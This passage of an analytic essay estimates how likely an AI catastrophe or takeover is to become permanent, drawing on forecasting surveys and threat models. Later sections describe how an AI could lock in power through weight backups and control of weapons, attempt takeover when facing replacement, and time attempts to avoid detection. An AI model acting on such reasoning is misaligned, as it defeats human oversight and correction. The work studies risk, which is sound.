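| Carlsmith | 40% | 95% | 0.38 | 5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 75% | 0.23 | 0.4% |
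| Aschenbrenner | 20% | 50% | 0.10 | 0.5% |
| Thorstad | 0.5% | 98% | 0.005 | 0.00002% |

These reviewers mostly agreed with Carlsmith about premise 6, which all nine put at 50% or higher. They disagreed much more about premise 5, whether a trillion-dollar disaster would turn into permanent disempowerment, with estimates ranging from 0.5% to 95%.

Their reasons confirm that the two premises address different questions. Thorstad gave premise 5 only 0.5% because he was sceptical that AI systems would permanently disempower humanity, but he was nearly certain that such an outcome would be an existential catastrophe. Aschenbrenner's and Tarsney's doubts about premise 6 concerned how bad the outcome would be, and neither argued that people would regain power. Aschenbrenner expected that any AI systems humans failed to correct would probably have values only subtly different from what people wanted,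 and that these might even be better than human values. Tarsney thought it plausible that in some of these futures humans ought to have given the AI systems power and had wrongly refused.

A reviewer can have a high factor and a low overall estimate. Nanda and the anonymous reviewer in the table both have a factor of 0.63, but Nanda's overall estimate is more than four times as high. The anonymous reviewer gave only a 10% chance that AI systems would cause the trillion-dollar damage, expecting earlier, smaller incidents to lead people to fix the problem. If people failed to fix it, this reviewer put the chance of permanent disempowerment at 90%.

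Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replaced Carlsmith's last three steps with a single 95% chance of existential catastrophe once people had deployed misaligned APS systems. His overall estimate was above 77%. He thought there was only a narrow range of capability in which an AI system could do enormous damage and people could still correct it. On that view, few systems could cause a trillion-dollar disaster without causing a permanent one, so it makes little sense to estimate the two separately.

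The second anonymous reviewer gave far less than 0.1% for premise 6, and Carlsmith marked this as a possible misreading. In his answers to the *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Garfinkel says his summary of the argument involves some "modest re-defining". Carlsmith had warned that the premises weren't precise enough for forecasting in the strict sense, so some of the differences in the table may come from reviewers interpreting the premises differently.

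Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who wasn't one of the twelve, tried the same exercise in the Alignment Newsletter before looking at Carlsmith's numbers. He got 3%, then revised this to about 4% because he thought he had set premise 4 too low. He said he differed from Carlsmith mainly because he was more optimistic about possible remedies, and he called the difference tiny compared with how uncertain they both were.

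### The trouble with multiplying many steps

Several reviewers, including Kokotajlo and Soares, worried that Carlsmith's method produces numbers that are too low. Carlsmith discusses this problem, known as the multiple-stage fallacy, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. One cause is that people hesitate to give very high probabilities. If someone caps every answer at 90%, the total can't go above 73% for an argument with three steps or 53% for one with six, even if every step is practically certain.

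Another cause, which affects premise 5 directly, is that it is hard to properly imagine all the earlier premises having come true and to update on that. Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of world. In a careless world, the chance of a trillion-dollar AI disaster is 70%, and the chance that such a disaster becomes permanent is also 70%. In a careful world, both chances are 10%. A forecaster who averages the two worlds would put the chance of permanence at 40%. But the disaster is more likely in a careless world, so its occurrence is evidence that this is one. Of 100 worlds of each kind, 70 careless worlds and 10 careful ones have the disaster, and it becomes permanent in 49 of the careless worlds and 1 of the careful ones. The correct chance of permanence after a disaster is therefore 50 out of 80, or 62.5%.

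Carlsmith tried to account for this, writing that after so much damage "things are looking dire", but nobody can check whether 40% is a large enough adjustment.

As a partial test, he restated the argument in three steps. He gave 65% for APS systems being feasible, 35% for alignment being much harder than building attractive misaligned systems, and 20% for deployed systems disempowering humans on a scale that amounts to existential catastrophe. The product is 4.6%, close to his original result. This is weak evidence that the number of steps made no difference, because he tried to keep his probabilities consistent across the versions. The shorter argument also gives no separate chance of recovery. Its 20% combines the damage, the permanence and the badness of the outcome, so a reader couldn't work out the 0.38 from it.

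Good Judgment asked the superforecasters whether multiplying their answers gave a different result from estimating the overall risk directly. For some of them, the difference was very large. One AI expert's six answers multiply to 0.4%, but their overall estimate was 15%. That expert gave 10% for premise 6, and a product of probabilities can't be larger than its smallest factor. The 15% must therefore include catastrophes outside the six premises, or else the expert didn't treat the steps as conditional on one another.

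Carlsmith's own estimates also varied widely, from about 1% to about 40% when he used low-end and high-end values for all the premises. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. He says that most of the people he talks to about AI risk are friends and colleagues who already worry about it, which may bias him towards higher numbers.

Soares and Lifland also objected to how the steps are set up. Carlsmith's list makes catastrophe look like the outcome that needs many things to go wrong, but they thought it at least as natural to ask how many things have to go right for humanity to reach safety. Premise 5 concerns power-seeking "in aggregate", by any number of AI systems, so containing one of them isn't enough.

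Suppose there are five serious incidents before 2070, and people have a 90% chance of containing each one, independently of the others. The chance that they fail to contain at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, which is almost exactly Carlsmith's credence in permanent disempowerment. But this 41% is the chance of permanent disempowerment only if people can never undo a failure of containment. If they could undo half of such failures, each incident would have a 5% chance of causing permanent disempowerment, and the chance over all five would be about 23%.

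## Non-recovery factors implied by forecasts at two levels of severity

Carlsmith and his reviewers directly estimated how likely a trillion-dollar AI disaster was to become permanent. Most forecasters have not, but some have estimated both the chance that AI will kill a large share of humanity and the chance that it will kill everyone. Dividing the second by the first gives an implied probability that such a disaster would end in extinction.

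### How the division works

Suppose someone puts the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 8%, and the chance that it causes human extinction by then at 2%. An event that kills everyone also kills a tenth, so the 2% is part of the 8%. Nobody survives in a quarter of the futures that contain the disaster:

P(extinction | disaster) = P(extinction) / P(disaster) = 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.25

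Both estimates must cover the same cause and use the same deadline, and every extinction must also count as a disaster. That last condition can fail if people under AI rule stop having children and the last of them die of old age, because AI might never have killed a tenth of the population within a few years.

The result is a non-recovery factor for extinction alone. The full factor for the same triggering event has a second term:

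P(no recovery | disaster) = P(extinction | disaster) + P(people survive but never recover | disaster)

The second term can't be negative, so the ratio is a minimum for the full factor. A forecaster with a ratio of 0.25 could believe either that humanity would recover from the other three quarters of disasters or that the survivors would live under AI rule forever.

### The 2008 survey

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked participants at an Oxford conference to guess the chance of various disasters before 2100. For superintelligent AI, the median was 10% for at least a million deaths, 5% for at least a billion and 5% for extinction. Dividing these medians gives an implied probability of extinction of 0.5 given at least a million deaths and 1.0 given at least a billion. The implied probability given at least a billion deaths is 0.1 for nuclear war and 0.2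 for the biggest engineered pandemic.

Taken at face value, the typical participant thought that an AI system able to kill a billion people would certainly kill the rest. But dividing medians is as risky as multiplying them was in the superforecasters' review of Carlsmith's report. Here are three invented participants:

| Participant | At least a billion deaths | Extinction | Own ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
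| A | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| B | 5% | 5% | 1.0 |
| C | 50% | 5% | 0.1 |

The median is 5% for both outcomes, so the ratio of medians is 1.0, as in the real survey. But the median of the three individual ratios is 0.1, and two of the three people think extinction unlikely even after a billion deaths. Sandberg and Bostrom plotted the individual answers to each question but didn't report individual ratios.

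Rounding could also have raised the ratio. Someone who thought 7% and 4% might well have written 5% for both. Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, although they suspected that some of them meant zero. If people left the extinction question blank for that reason more often than the other questions, the true extinction median was lower than 5%. They advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt", which applies at least as much to the ratio of 1.0.

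### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, collected more careful forecasts in 2022. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked in teams from June to October, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade one another. They counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, and counted any fall in the population below 5,000 as extinction.

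For AI by 2100, the median AI expert put catastrophe at 12% and extinction at 3%, a ratio of 0.25. The superforecasters' medians were 2.13% and 0.38%, a ratio of 0.18. The experts thought an AI catastrophe nearly six times as likely, but their ratio was only 1.4 times as high. Judging by the medians, the two groups disagreed much more about whether AI would cause a catastrophe than about whether everyone would die in it. Carlsmith's reviewers, by contrast, disagreed widely about whether a disaster would become permanent, though their disaster only had to cause $1 trillion of damage.

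The superforecasters also thought AI catastrophes were more likely than most to end in extinction. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* puts their median for a catastrophe from any cause at 9%. Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, gave their median for extinction from any cause as 1% in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The ratio of extinction to catastrophe is therefore 0.11. For nuclear war the ratio was far lower, roughly 0.01 to 0.02, because they considered nuclear war almost twice as likely as AI to kill 10% of humanity but about a tenth as likely to cause extinction.

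Several teams explained their AI forecasts by arguing that killing almost everyone would take enormous effort and that an AI system would have little reason to try. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara. Another said a hostile AI would have no more need to exterminate people in remote places than to exterminate raccoons, because neither would threaten it.

These are good reasons to expect survivors, but not recovery. Raccoons survive in a world that humans run, and they have no prospect of running it themselves. If an AI system spared remote villages because they could never challenge it, the villagers would survive, but humanity could still have lost its long-term prospects. A forecaster who accepts the raccoon argument should give a low probability of extinction after a disaster, but could consistently give a high non-recovery factor. One team did give a reason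 relevant to recovery. It expected the world's major military powers to attack a hostile AI while the AI was still trying to control the supply of chips and robots.

The ratio also depends on the deadline. For 2030, the superforecasters put an AI catastrophe at 0.01% and extinction at 0.0001%, a ratio of 0.01, far below the 0.18 for 2100. They may have thought that AI systems late in the century would be much more capable of turning a catastrophe into extinction. But the deadline itself also lowers the ratio, because a catastrophe that began in 2029 and killed the last survivors in 2035 would count towards the 2030 forecast for catastrophe but not the one for extinction.

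A disaster could also start before 2100 but cause extinction only after that date. In a follow-up survey after the tournament, 78 superforecasters estimated the probability of extinction if someone develops AGI by 2070. Their median was 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200. Part of the increase presumably comes from disasters that start after 2100, and part may come from earlier ones that take decades to kill everyone.

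Estimates of tiny probabilities can also change greatly with the format of the question. When the institute asked members of the public its extinction question, their median answer was 5% in one format and about 1 in 15 million in another. Forecasters with practice in probabilities are probably more consistent, but a ratio calculated from a probability as low as 0.0001% shouldn't be given much weight.

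Past accuracy can't settle which group to trust either. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts did about equally well on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. A companion article, Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, adds that accuracy on these questions did not correlate with beliefs about existential risk. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side substantially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

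### Asking for the conditional probability directly

The simplest way to avoid the problem with medians is to ask people directly for the conditional probability. Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series* does this on Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts. Users estimate the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100, the chance that AI would be its cause, and the chance that an AI catastrophe would reduce the population by 95% or more. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a post by the series' creator, defines a catastrophe as the loss of at least 10% of the population within five years, and near-extinction as the loss of at least 95% within 25 years.

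In October 2024, Metaculus users gave a 30% chance that the population would fall by at least 10%, a 37% chance that AI would be the cause of a global catastrophe if one occurred, and a 68% chance that an AI catastrophe would lead to near-extinction. Multiplying these gives a 7.5% chance of near-extinction from AI by 2100. The 68% is the closest figure in the series to a non-recovery factor.

That number has since fallen by more than half, from 68% to 57% by December 2024, according to Metaculus, and to 30% by November 2025, the latest value found. If the other two numbers from October 2024 stayed the same, the fall to 30% would cut the 7.5% to 3.3%. The number of forecasters rose only from 226 to 230 during the first drop, which suggests that a few people's answers can move the median a long way. It rose to 309 during the later drop, so that drop may reflect who was forecasting as much as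 any new evidence about AI. Metaculus's number for AI as the cause of a global catastrophe had also fallen, to 25%, by June 2026.

*Some global catastrophic risk estimates* gives an older set of forecasts, weighted toward forecasters with better track records. Between June 2022 and September 2023, the probability of an AI catastrophe rose from 3.06% to 6.16%, and the probability of near-extinction from AI rose from 1.56% to 3.39%. Both roughly doubled, but the ratio of the second to the first rose only from 0.51 to 0.55, so the forecasters came to see an AI catastrophe as more likely but not much more deadly.

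The figures for other causes are much lower on Metaculus too. Forecasters there put the chance of near-extinction at 5% given a nuclear catastrophe (October 2025) and 8% given a biological one (autumn 2024). So they consistently treated AI as a different kind of risk, even as their estimate for AI changed.

| Forecast | Triggering event | Worse outcome | Ratio for AI | Ratio for nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
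| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | At least 1 billion deaths | Extinction | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Tournament, AI experts, 2022 | Over 10% die within 5 years | Extinction, or under 5,000 people left | 0.25 | – |
| Tournament, superforecasters, 2022 | Over 10% die within 5 years | Extinction, or under 5,000 people left | 0.18 | About 0.01 to 0.02 |
| Metaculus, weighted by track record, September 2023 | Population falls at least 10% within 5 years | Population falls at least 95% within 25 years | 0.55 | 0.02 |
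| Metaculus, direct question, late 2025 | Population falls at least 10% within 5 years | Population falls at least 95% | 0.30 | 0.05 |

The Metaculus rows use near-extinction, a loss of 95% of today's population, which would leave about 400 million people who might rebuild. Unlike the extinction ratios in the other rows, the Metaculus figures are therefore not minimums for the non-recovery factor. They could be too high if survivors usually recover, or too low if AI systems often keep power after killing far fewer people.

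Metaculus users also have little to gain from getting this question right. The site awards points for accuracy. A user joked about a similar question that the best strategy was to give extinction the lowest possible probability, since nobody would be left to score the forecast. In the discussion below *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, another commenter replied that hardly anyone could have this motive. He put the chance that a given user will be alive in 2100, with Metaculus still running and the points still mattering to them, at roughly 1 in 10,000. By that estimate, the points also give users almost no reason to be accurate.

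The tournament's organisers handled this by rewarding participants for predicting each other's forecasts. These predictions can be scored straight away, but the method rewards knowing the crowd's opinion, which may be wrong.

### Sceptics and worried experts over longer horizons

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues followed up the tournament with a project, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, that brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The eleven "concerned" participants were experts suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

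Rosenberg and colleagues' main question came closer to existential catastrophe in Ord's sense, because it included unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction. They defined such a collapse as either annual world output falling below $1 trillion, in 2022 dollars, or the population falling below one million, before 2100 and staying there continuously for at least a million years.

This definition makes permanence part of the outcome and sets a very strict standard for it. It also leaves out most of what people fear from a takeover with survivors. If AI systems ran a thriving economy in which eight billion people had no power, output and population would both be far above the definition's limits. The research team first wanted something closer to Ord's definition but couldn't find a satisfactory test for an unrecoverable dystopia. One reader told them that their definition covered only about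 a quarter of the probability he gave to existential catastrophe from AI takeover, since he saw no reason for the economy to collapse. For someone with his views, a 5% forecast on this question would imply about 20% for permanent takeovers of every kind.

By the end of the project, the concerned group's median probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median was still more than 160 times the sceptics'.

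The groups' forecasts were much closer on a question about the next thousand years. The question covered a wider set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, a major fall in population or very low self-reported well-being. The concerned group's median forecast was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%.

Rosenberg and colleagues lengthened the horizon and widened the outcome together, so their figures don't show that time alone closes the gap. Many of the added outcomes allow recovery. People could regain control of their future after a century of misery, and a population can grow back. Dividing the sceptics' 0.12% by their 30% would give 0.004, but that isn't a non-recovery factor, because the 0.12% covers the period to 2100 and the 30% covers a thousand years.

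Other answers suggest that timing explains a good part of the disagreement. Both groups expected AI to outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. The median date for AI replacing humans as the main force determining the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. The typical sceptic therefore expected humans to lose their leading role eventually, but this leaves open whether that would be a catastrophe and whether people could reverse it. The two groups also disagreed about whether killing all humans would remain difficult for an advanced AI, which directly affects the extinction ratio.

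### Forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute used the tournament's threshold again when it surveyed its regular expert panel in May and June 2026. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would directly cause the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. Some panel members expected smaller disasters to prompt protective measures before any event could kill that many people.

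The article has no extinction forecast, so it provides no ratio to compare with the tournament's 0.25 and 0.18. It does show how to avoid the problem with medians. The institute divided each respondent's estimate of the risk of a catastrophe from AI by their estimate of the risk from all causes, then took the median of those ratios. For a scenario of rapid progress, the median expert attributed about 67% of the total risk to AI. Dividing the two medians, 10% by 15%, happens to give the same answer. If the institute also asked about extinction, the same calculation would give a median non-recovery factor for extinction.

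The panel also forecast a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert thought this 62% likely by 2050. For a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity by the same date, the medians were 1% with slow progress and 5% with rapid progress. Dividing these by 62% implies that roughly 2% to 8% of the smaller events would be, or be followed by, the larger catastrophe. The division is only approximate because the 62% wasn't tied to either scenario. Even a forecaster who thought every larger catastrophe permanent would then give a small non-recovery factor for the smaller event, unless AI could also take power permanently without mass deaths.

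MIT FutureTech's study of 272 experts, which put dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5%, can't be used to calculate a ratio either, because the top level of its severity scale covers both "more than a million deaths" and an existential threat to humanity. An expert who expects an AI-assisted pandemic with two million deaths and one who expects extinction would choose the same level.

All of these forecasts count only events that kill people or do some other measurable damage. If AI systems gained control of governments, armies and factories without killing anyone, the takeover would be left out of both the numerator and the denominator of an extinction ratio. Suppose that 10 of 100 possible futures contain an AI disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, and that 2 of those 10 end in extinction while humanity recovers in the other 8. In 15 more futures, AI takes over without killing anyone, and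 12 of those takeovers are permanent. The extinction ratio is 2 in 10, or 0.2. But if the triggering event is any AI disaster or takeover, humanity fails to recover in 14 of 25 futures, and the non-recovery factor is 0.56.

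## Why a surviving AI could make the loss permanent

Whether an AI takeover is permanent, with or without mass deaths, depends largely on what the AI does afterwards. A surviving AI agent, meaning an AI system that can still pursue goals and act after the catastrophe it caused, could look for signs of recovery and act to stop it. Nuclear weapons and viruses cannot deliberately stop survivors from rebuilding. Ord relies on this difference when he argues that the AI itself would prevent recovery.

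With a completed takeover as the triggering event, the case for a non-recovery factor near one has five premises:

1. The AI survives the catastrophe.
2. It keeps its goals.
3. A human recovery would threaten those goals.
4. It stays far more capable than the survivors.
5. It can maintain its hardware without willing human labour.

If all five premises stay true for as long as humanity would otherwise have lasted, people never regain their long-term prospects. The probability that all five hold is a minimum for the factor, because the loss could also be permanent for other reasons, such as the AI killing everyone and then breaking down. Someone who gave each premise 90%, assuming the earlier ones are true, would get 0.9⁵, or 59%. Giving each one 95% would result in 77%. So a factor near one requires either near certainty about every premise or a reason to expect permanence even if one of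 them fails.

### How an AI could stay in power

No human regime has lasted forever, but that may be a poor guide to how long AI rule would last. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill explains that rulers have lost control of the future because they die, can't choose the next generation's values and can't build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes. Inventions, rebellions, natural disasters and foreign rivals also upset their plans. He thinks advanced AI could remove most of these obstacles. If Stalin could have trained an AI to imitate him closely, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself that would never die of old age.

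MacAskill draws on *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Lock-in means that a state of the world lasts for a very long time and resists change. Their main example, as he retells it, is a dominant world power that wants its constitution to last indefinitely. The power builds an AGI to enforce it and designs every military and police robot to obey it. These systems also watch for anyone trying to build armed AI that wouldn't obey the constitution.

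The world power then stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, in several places, so that destroying one site achieves little. The working AGI will change as it learns, so the rulers can reload the original from storage and have it check whether the newer versions' goals have changed. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

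In that example, humans choose the goal, but a misaligned AI that had already taken over could use the same methods to protect its own. Backups would help it survive, checks against the original would help preserve its goal, and control of weapons and industry would keep people from catching up.

A surviving AI could secure its power in stages, without first planning for the next million years. Forethought's essay describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government that is secure for 10 years uses that time to secure the next 20, then uses those 20 years to secure the next 40. If the periods kept doubling, the government would pass a million years in power during the 17th period.

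Whether it gets that far depends on how the risk of losing power changes over time. To use invented figures, a 5% risk in every period leaves only a 42% chance of surviving all 17. If the risk starts at 5% and halves each period, the chance is about 90%, and adding more periods hardly lowers it. A low risk of overthrow therefore isn't enough for permanence if it stays constant. A steady risk of 1% per century would give AI rule a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years and practically no chance of lasting a million.

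MacAskill gives two reasons to expect the risk to keep falling. A civilisation that has already invented nearly everything would face few surprises from new technology, and better forecasting would help its rulers avoid mistakes and prepare for natural disasters. He considers lasting effects of this kind reasonably likely this century. But his argument depends on technologies that nobody has built, and no historical regime provides a test of it.

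### Why survivors might never recover

Some of the tournament's forecasters expected an AI to spare people in remote places because they would pose no threat. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an answer on the website AISafety.info, adds that this would be true only as long as they didn't start rebuilding civilisation. If the AI spares survivors only because they are weak, trying to recover would put them in danger, so the loss could be permanent.

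People could also die without the AI targeting them. According to the same answer, an AI with uncontested control of the world could expand its industry much faster than humans ever have. It might cover the Earth's surface with factories and data centres, heat it with their waste or capture all the sun's energy. A nuclear explosion has a limited radius and antibodies can stop a virus, but this growth might continue until the AI ran out of matter and energy in the solar system.

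According to the answer, human life would eventually die out if the AI cared only about something alien to us, but people might survive if it cared about them a little, perhaps because of a deal.

Even then, people might not recover. An AI could treat them as humans treat gorillas in a well-run reserve, giving them food, medicine and peace while preventing them from ever governing themselves.

### The lack of a second attempt

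Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a related argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to Adler's review of the book, they think people could learn to align a superintelligence by trial and error if they had enough attempts, as the pioneers of flight did with aircraft. Some of those pioneers died, but others could learn from the crashes. After a failed attempt to align a superintelligence, there might be nobody left to learn from it.

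Yudkowsky had already made this point in a Time article, excerpted in *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*. He wrote that humanity wouldn't get to learn from its mistake "because you are dead". A comment quoted in *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contrasts the time when people can observe their failures with the time when "failure kills the observer".

A mistake can also be final without killing anyone. In 1982, NASA engineers sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars a faulty command that overwrote the data it used to point its antenna. They never regained contact, so they couldn't send a correction. If an AI controlled every army and data centre, people might know what they had done wrong and still have no way to fix it.

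A common reply is that people can learn from weaker AI systems whose failures they survive. This is true, but they may still get only one attempt at a system that can take over. The disagreement is about whether lessons from the weaker systems will apply to that one. Either way, these lessons lower the probability of a takeover but have little effect on the chance of recovering from one.

The argument's starting assumption is that failure is final, and its conclusion is that people must get alignment right in advance. So it also isn't independent evidence that a takeover would be permanent. The reasons for thinking failure is final have to come from the five premises.

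### When one AI ruler replaces another

Several AI systems might survive the takeover and fight each other. An AI regime could fall to a rival AI, as human regimes have often fallen to foreign rivals, but that wouldn't by itself free people. They would benefit if the winning AI wanted them to govern themselves, or if one side needed their help badly enough to give them real power in return. They might also have a chance to regain control if the war destroyed every AI involved, though it could also destroy much of what they needed to rebuild.

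The AI systems might not fight. Forethought's essay suggests that two powers could agree on a treaty and build all their military AI to obey it, if each could inspect the other's systems well enough to verify this. Rivals could also settle into a lasting balance if territory were much easier to defend than to conquer. MacAskill thinks this may be true of star systems, in which case whoever claimed them first could keep them indefinitely. People who had no territory at the start might never get any. But the defender's advantage would also protect a human enclave that had kept its own land and weapons.

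The AI's goals could also change over time. Humans seem to store their values as a mixture of habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, and new experiences can shift them. If AI systems store their goals in the same way, continued learning may gradually change those goals.

A misaligned AI would also have to make sure that its more capable successors shared its goals, which is a version of the problem its human developers failed to solve. The stored original could check the successors, but they might outmatch it as badly as it outmatched people. The AI could avoid this problem by making only exact copies of itself, but it would then stop improving and might lose to a rival that kept improving.

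This is a good objection to the premise that the AI keeps its goals, but it doesn't do much to show that humans would recover. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define a feature of the world as locked in once there is much less uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run, even if other things keep changing. AI rulers could change their goals many times while humans remained powerless. To recover, humans would need a change that leads some future AI to give power back.

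If goals drifted at random among everything an AI could want, they would hardly ever come to include human values, but the drift might not be random. Ord pointed out in his 2024 talk that language models learn a great deal about human values from the human writing they train on, so the remaining challenge is to make them care. A later AI could come to care about values that its predecessor understood and ignored. Nobody has good evidence about how likely this is.

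Even if AI rulers often fall, humans are unlikely to recover if another AI usually takes over. In a simple model, each AI ruler has a 50% chance of ruling forever. When one falls, humans regain power 10% of the time, and otherwise another AI takes over with the same odds. Each ruler therefore has a 50% chance of lasting, a 5% chance of giving way to humans and a 45% chance of giving way to another AI. The last outcome only repeats the same odds, so the chance that humans eventually recover is 5 / (5 + 50), or about 9%, and the non-recovery factor is about 0.91. If humans instead regained power after half of the falls, their chance of recovery would be 25 / (25 + 50), or about 33%, and the factor would be about 0.67.

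### When humans could regain power

Humans are more likely to recover if the AI has no reason to stop them. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, points out that showing AI systems could seize vast power isn't enough to show that humans would be disempowered. Similarly, a takeover need not be permanent. An AI might seize power to complete some limited task and then have no further use for it, or it might leave Earth and ignore what people do there.

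An AI with access to space could also give up very little by leaving people alone. According to Forethought, a few minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to galaxies beyond it. For an AI that could use all the resources in those places, the Earth would be a tiny fraction of the total.

Even an AI that was indifferent to people would have a reason to limit their recovery, because people who had built one powerful AI could build another with different goals. It could destroy every chip factory and leave farms and cities alone. People would then survive, perhaps comfortably, but be unable to develop any further. The AI might also let people run the Earth freely and keep everything beyond it for itself. Whether that counted as recovery would depend on how much of its potential humanity had to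 regain. If the value of the future grows with the resources available, one planet would provide only a very small share of that value.

The system that caused the disaster might also not be an agent. Ord noted that language models aren't inherently agents, so the threat he had focused on in *The Precipice* doesn't directly apply to them, though he expected people would be able to build powerful agents out of them. If a system causes enormous damage but has no goals of its own, it has no reason to stop people from repairing the damage. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) similarly consider an AI that resists correction "qualitatively harder to recover from" than one that merely behaves unpredictably.

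They also reviewed 19 studies of AI systems available up to mid-2025 to assess the evidence for eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. They rated self-preservation "weakly plausible". They rated autonomous replication, an AI's ability to copy itself without help, only "speculative", because the two available studies had conflicting results. Both properties affect whether an AI could survive attempts to shut it down.

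The ratings describe the quality of the evidence and aren't probabilities. None of the studies gave strong reason to think its results would hold in real-world use, and Uuk and colleagues think that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities under realistic conditions. Weak evidence about existing systems is mainly a reason to think a takeover less likely, rather than less permanent, because an AI that completed one would already have survived human attempts to stop it.

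Humans would also have a real chance if the AI had only just won. Sabotage, organised resistance or a lucky attack might succeed before the AI had secured its position. But their chances could shrink quickly. Suppose humans start with a thousand times as much industry as the AI and double it every 20 years, while the AI doubles its own every year. After 20 years, the AI would have more than 500 times as much as they did. To grow this fast, the AI would need working mines, power plants and chip factories, many of which it might have damaged in taking over.

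If the AI needed people to run those facilities, they could refuse, which is why the premise about hardware refers to willing labour. The AI might get that labour through threats or persuasion. Forethought's essay argues that a future dictatorship could design its AI workers, and perhaps eventually human children, to support it, and so would not need to watch them for signs of rebellion. Until an AI could do something like that or run its own infrastructure, human workers would have leverage over it that survivors in a remote village would not.

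### How far the argument reaches

The estimate depends heavily on the triggering event being a completed takeover. An AI that has defeated every army and survived every attempt to shut it down has already shown that it is hard to destroy and more capable than its opponents. If it can also run its own infrastructure, 99% seems reasonable for each of the premises about survival, capability and hardware. The premise about goals can also be weaker, because the loss stays permanent as long as no later AI gives power back. If that premise is given 95%, and the premise that a human recovery would threaten the AI's goals is given 90%, the minimum factor is about 0.83. These numbers are rough judgements, and the 90% is the hardest to defend because it depends on what the AI wants.

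The argument doesn't support a similar factor for lesser AI disasters, such as one that causes a trillion dollars in damage or kills a tenth of humanity. People might shut down the AI responsible, or it might never have been capable of taking over. If 20 out of 100 such disasters led to a completed takeover and humanity recovered from the other 80, a factor of 0.83 for takeovers would imply a factor of only about 0.17 for the disasters.

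## Takeover attempts that fail

An AI could also seek power and do serious harm but fail to take over, because people shut it down before it controls anything important or retake the systems it seized. Counting these failures lowers the non-recovery factor. If one attempt in ten succeeds and humanity recovers from all the others, a factor of 0.83 for completed takeovers becomes about 0.08 for takeover attempts.

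Some outcomes fall between failure and success. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith imagines an AI with so many backup copies that people could destroy them all only by doing something extreme, such as shutting down the internet or destroying every computer. If people did that, the attempt would have failed, but stopping it would have caused enormous damage. If they refused, the AI would keep some of its power, and Carlsmith doubts that this would be stable, since the AI would still have reasons to gain more.

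### Why an AI might try despite poor odds

An AI that misjudges its chances might attempt a takeover that will probably fail. Carlsmith expects weaker systems to misbehave more often in situations where people will catch them, because they are worse at predicting when they will be caught.

An AI could also attempt a takeover knowing that it will probably fail, because it has little to lose. Suppose it has a 5% chance of taking over today and expects a 50% chance in three years. If it is 80% likely to still be running with the same goals by then, waiting gives it a 40% chance, so waiting is the better option. But if its developers plan to replace it next month, 5% is the best chance it will get. An AI that has behaved well for years might also attempt a takeover if other AI systems had already disrupted civilisation enough to make the attempt worthwhile.

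More capable AI systems should make fewer takeover attempts that fail, because they can better predict which ones people would detect and stop. Carlsmith notes that the awareness that lets an AI see the benefits of power may be closely related to the awareness that helps it avoid getting caught. If so, the period of clumsy, open attempts could be very short or never happen, even if overall AI capabilities grow gradually.

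A fall in the number of failed attempts would therefore be hard to interpret. Developers might have corrected their systems' goals, or the systems might have learned to wait for a better opportunity. And if capable systems try only when they expect a good chance of winning, the failures of weaker systems are poor evidence of how often the stronger ones would fail.

### Warning shots and correction

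Stopping a power-seeking AI, which Carlsmith calls correction, can be easy or very hard. A lab might notice that a system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and simply shut the system down. It would be much harder to remove an AI that had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world.

Carlsmith uses the term "warning shots" for cases where a fairly weak system seeks power, such as by lying to humans or breaking out of a contained environment, and people detect and correct it. Researchers might also provoke such behaviour deliberately under controlled conditions. He would prefer warning shots to come early, when they are easier to contain and leave more time to work on the underlying problem.

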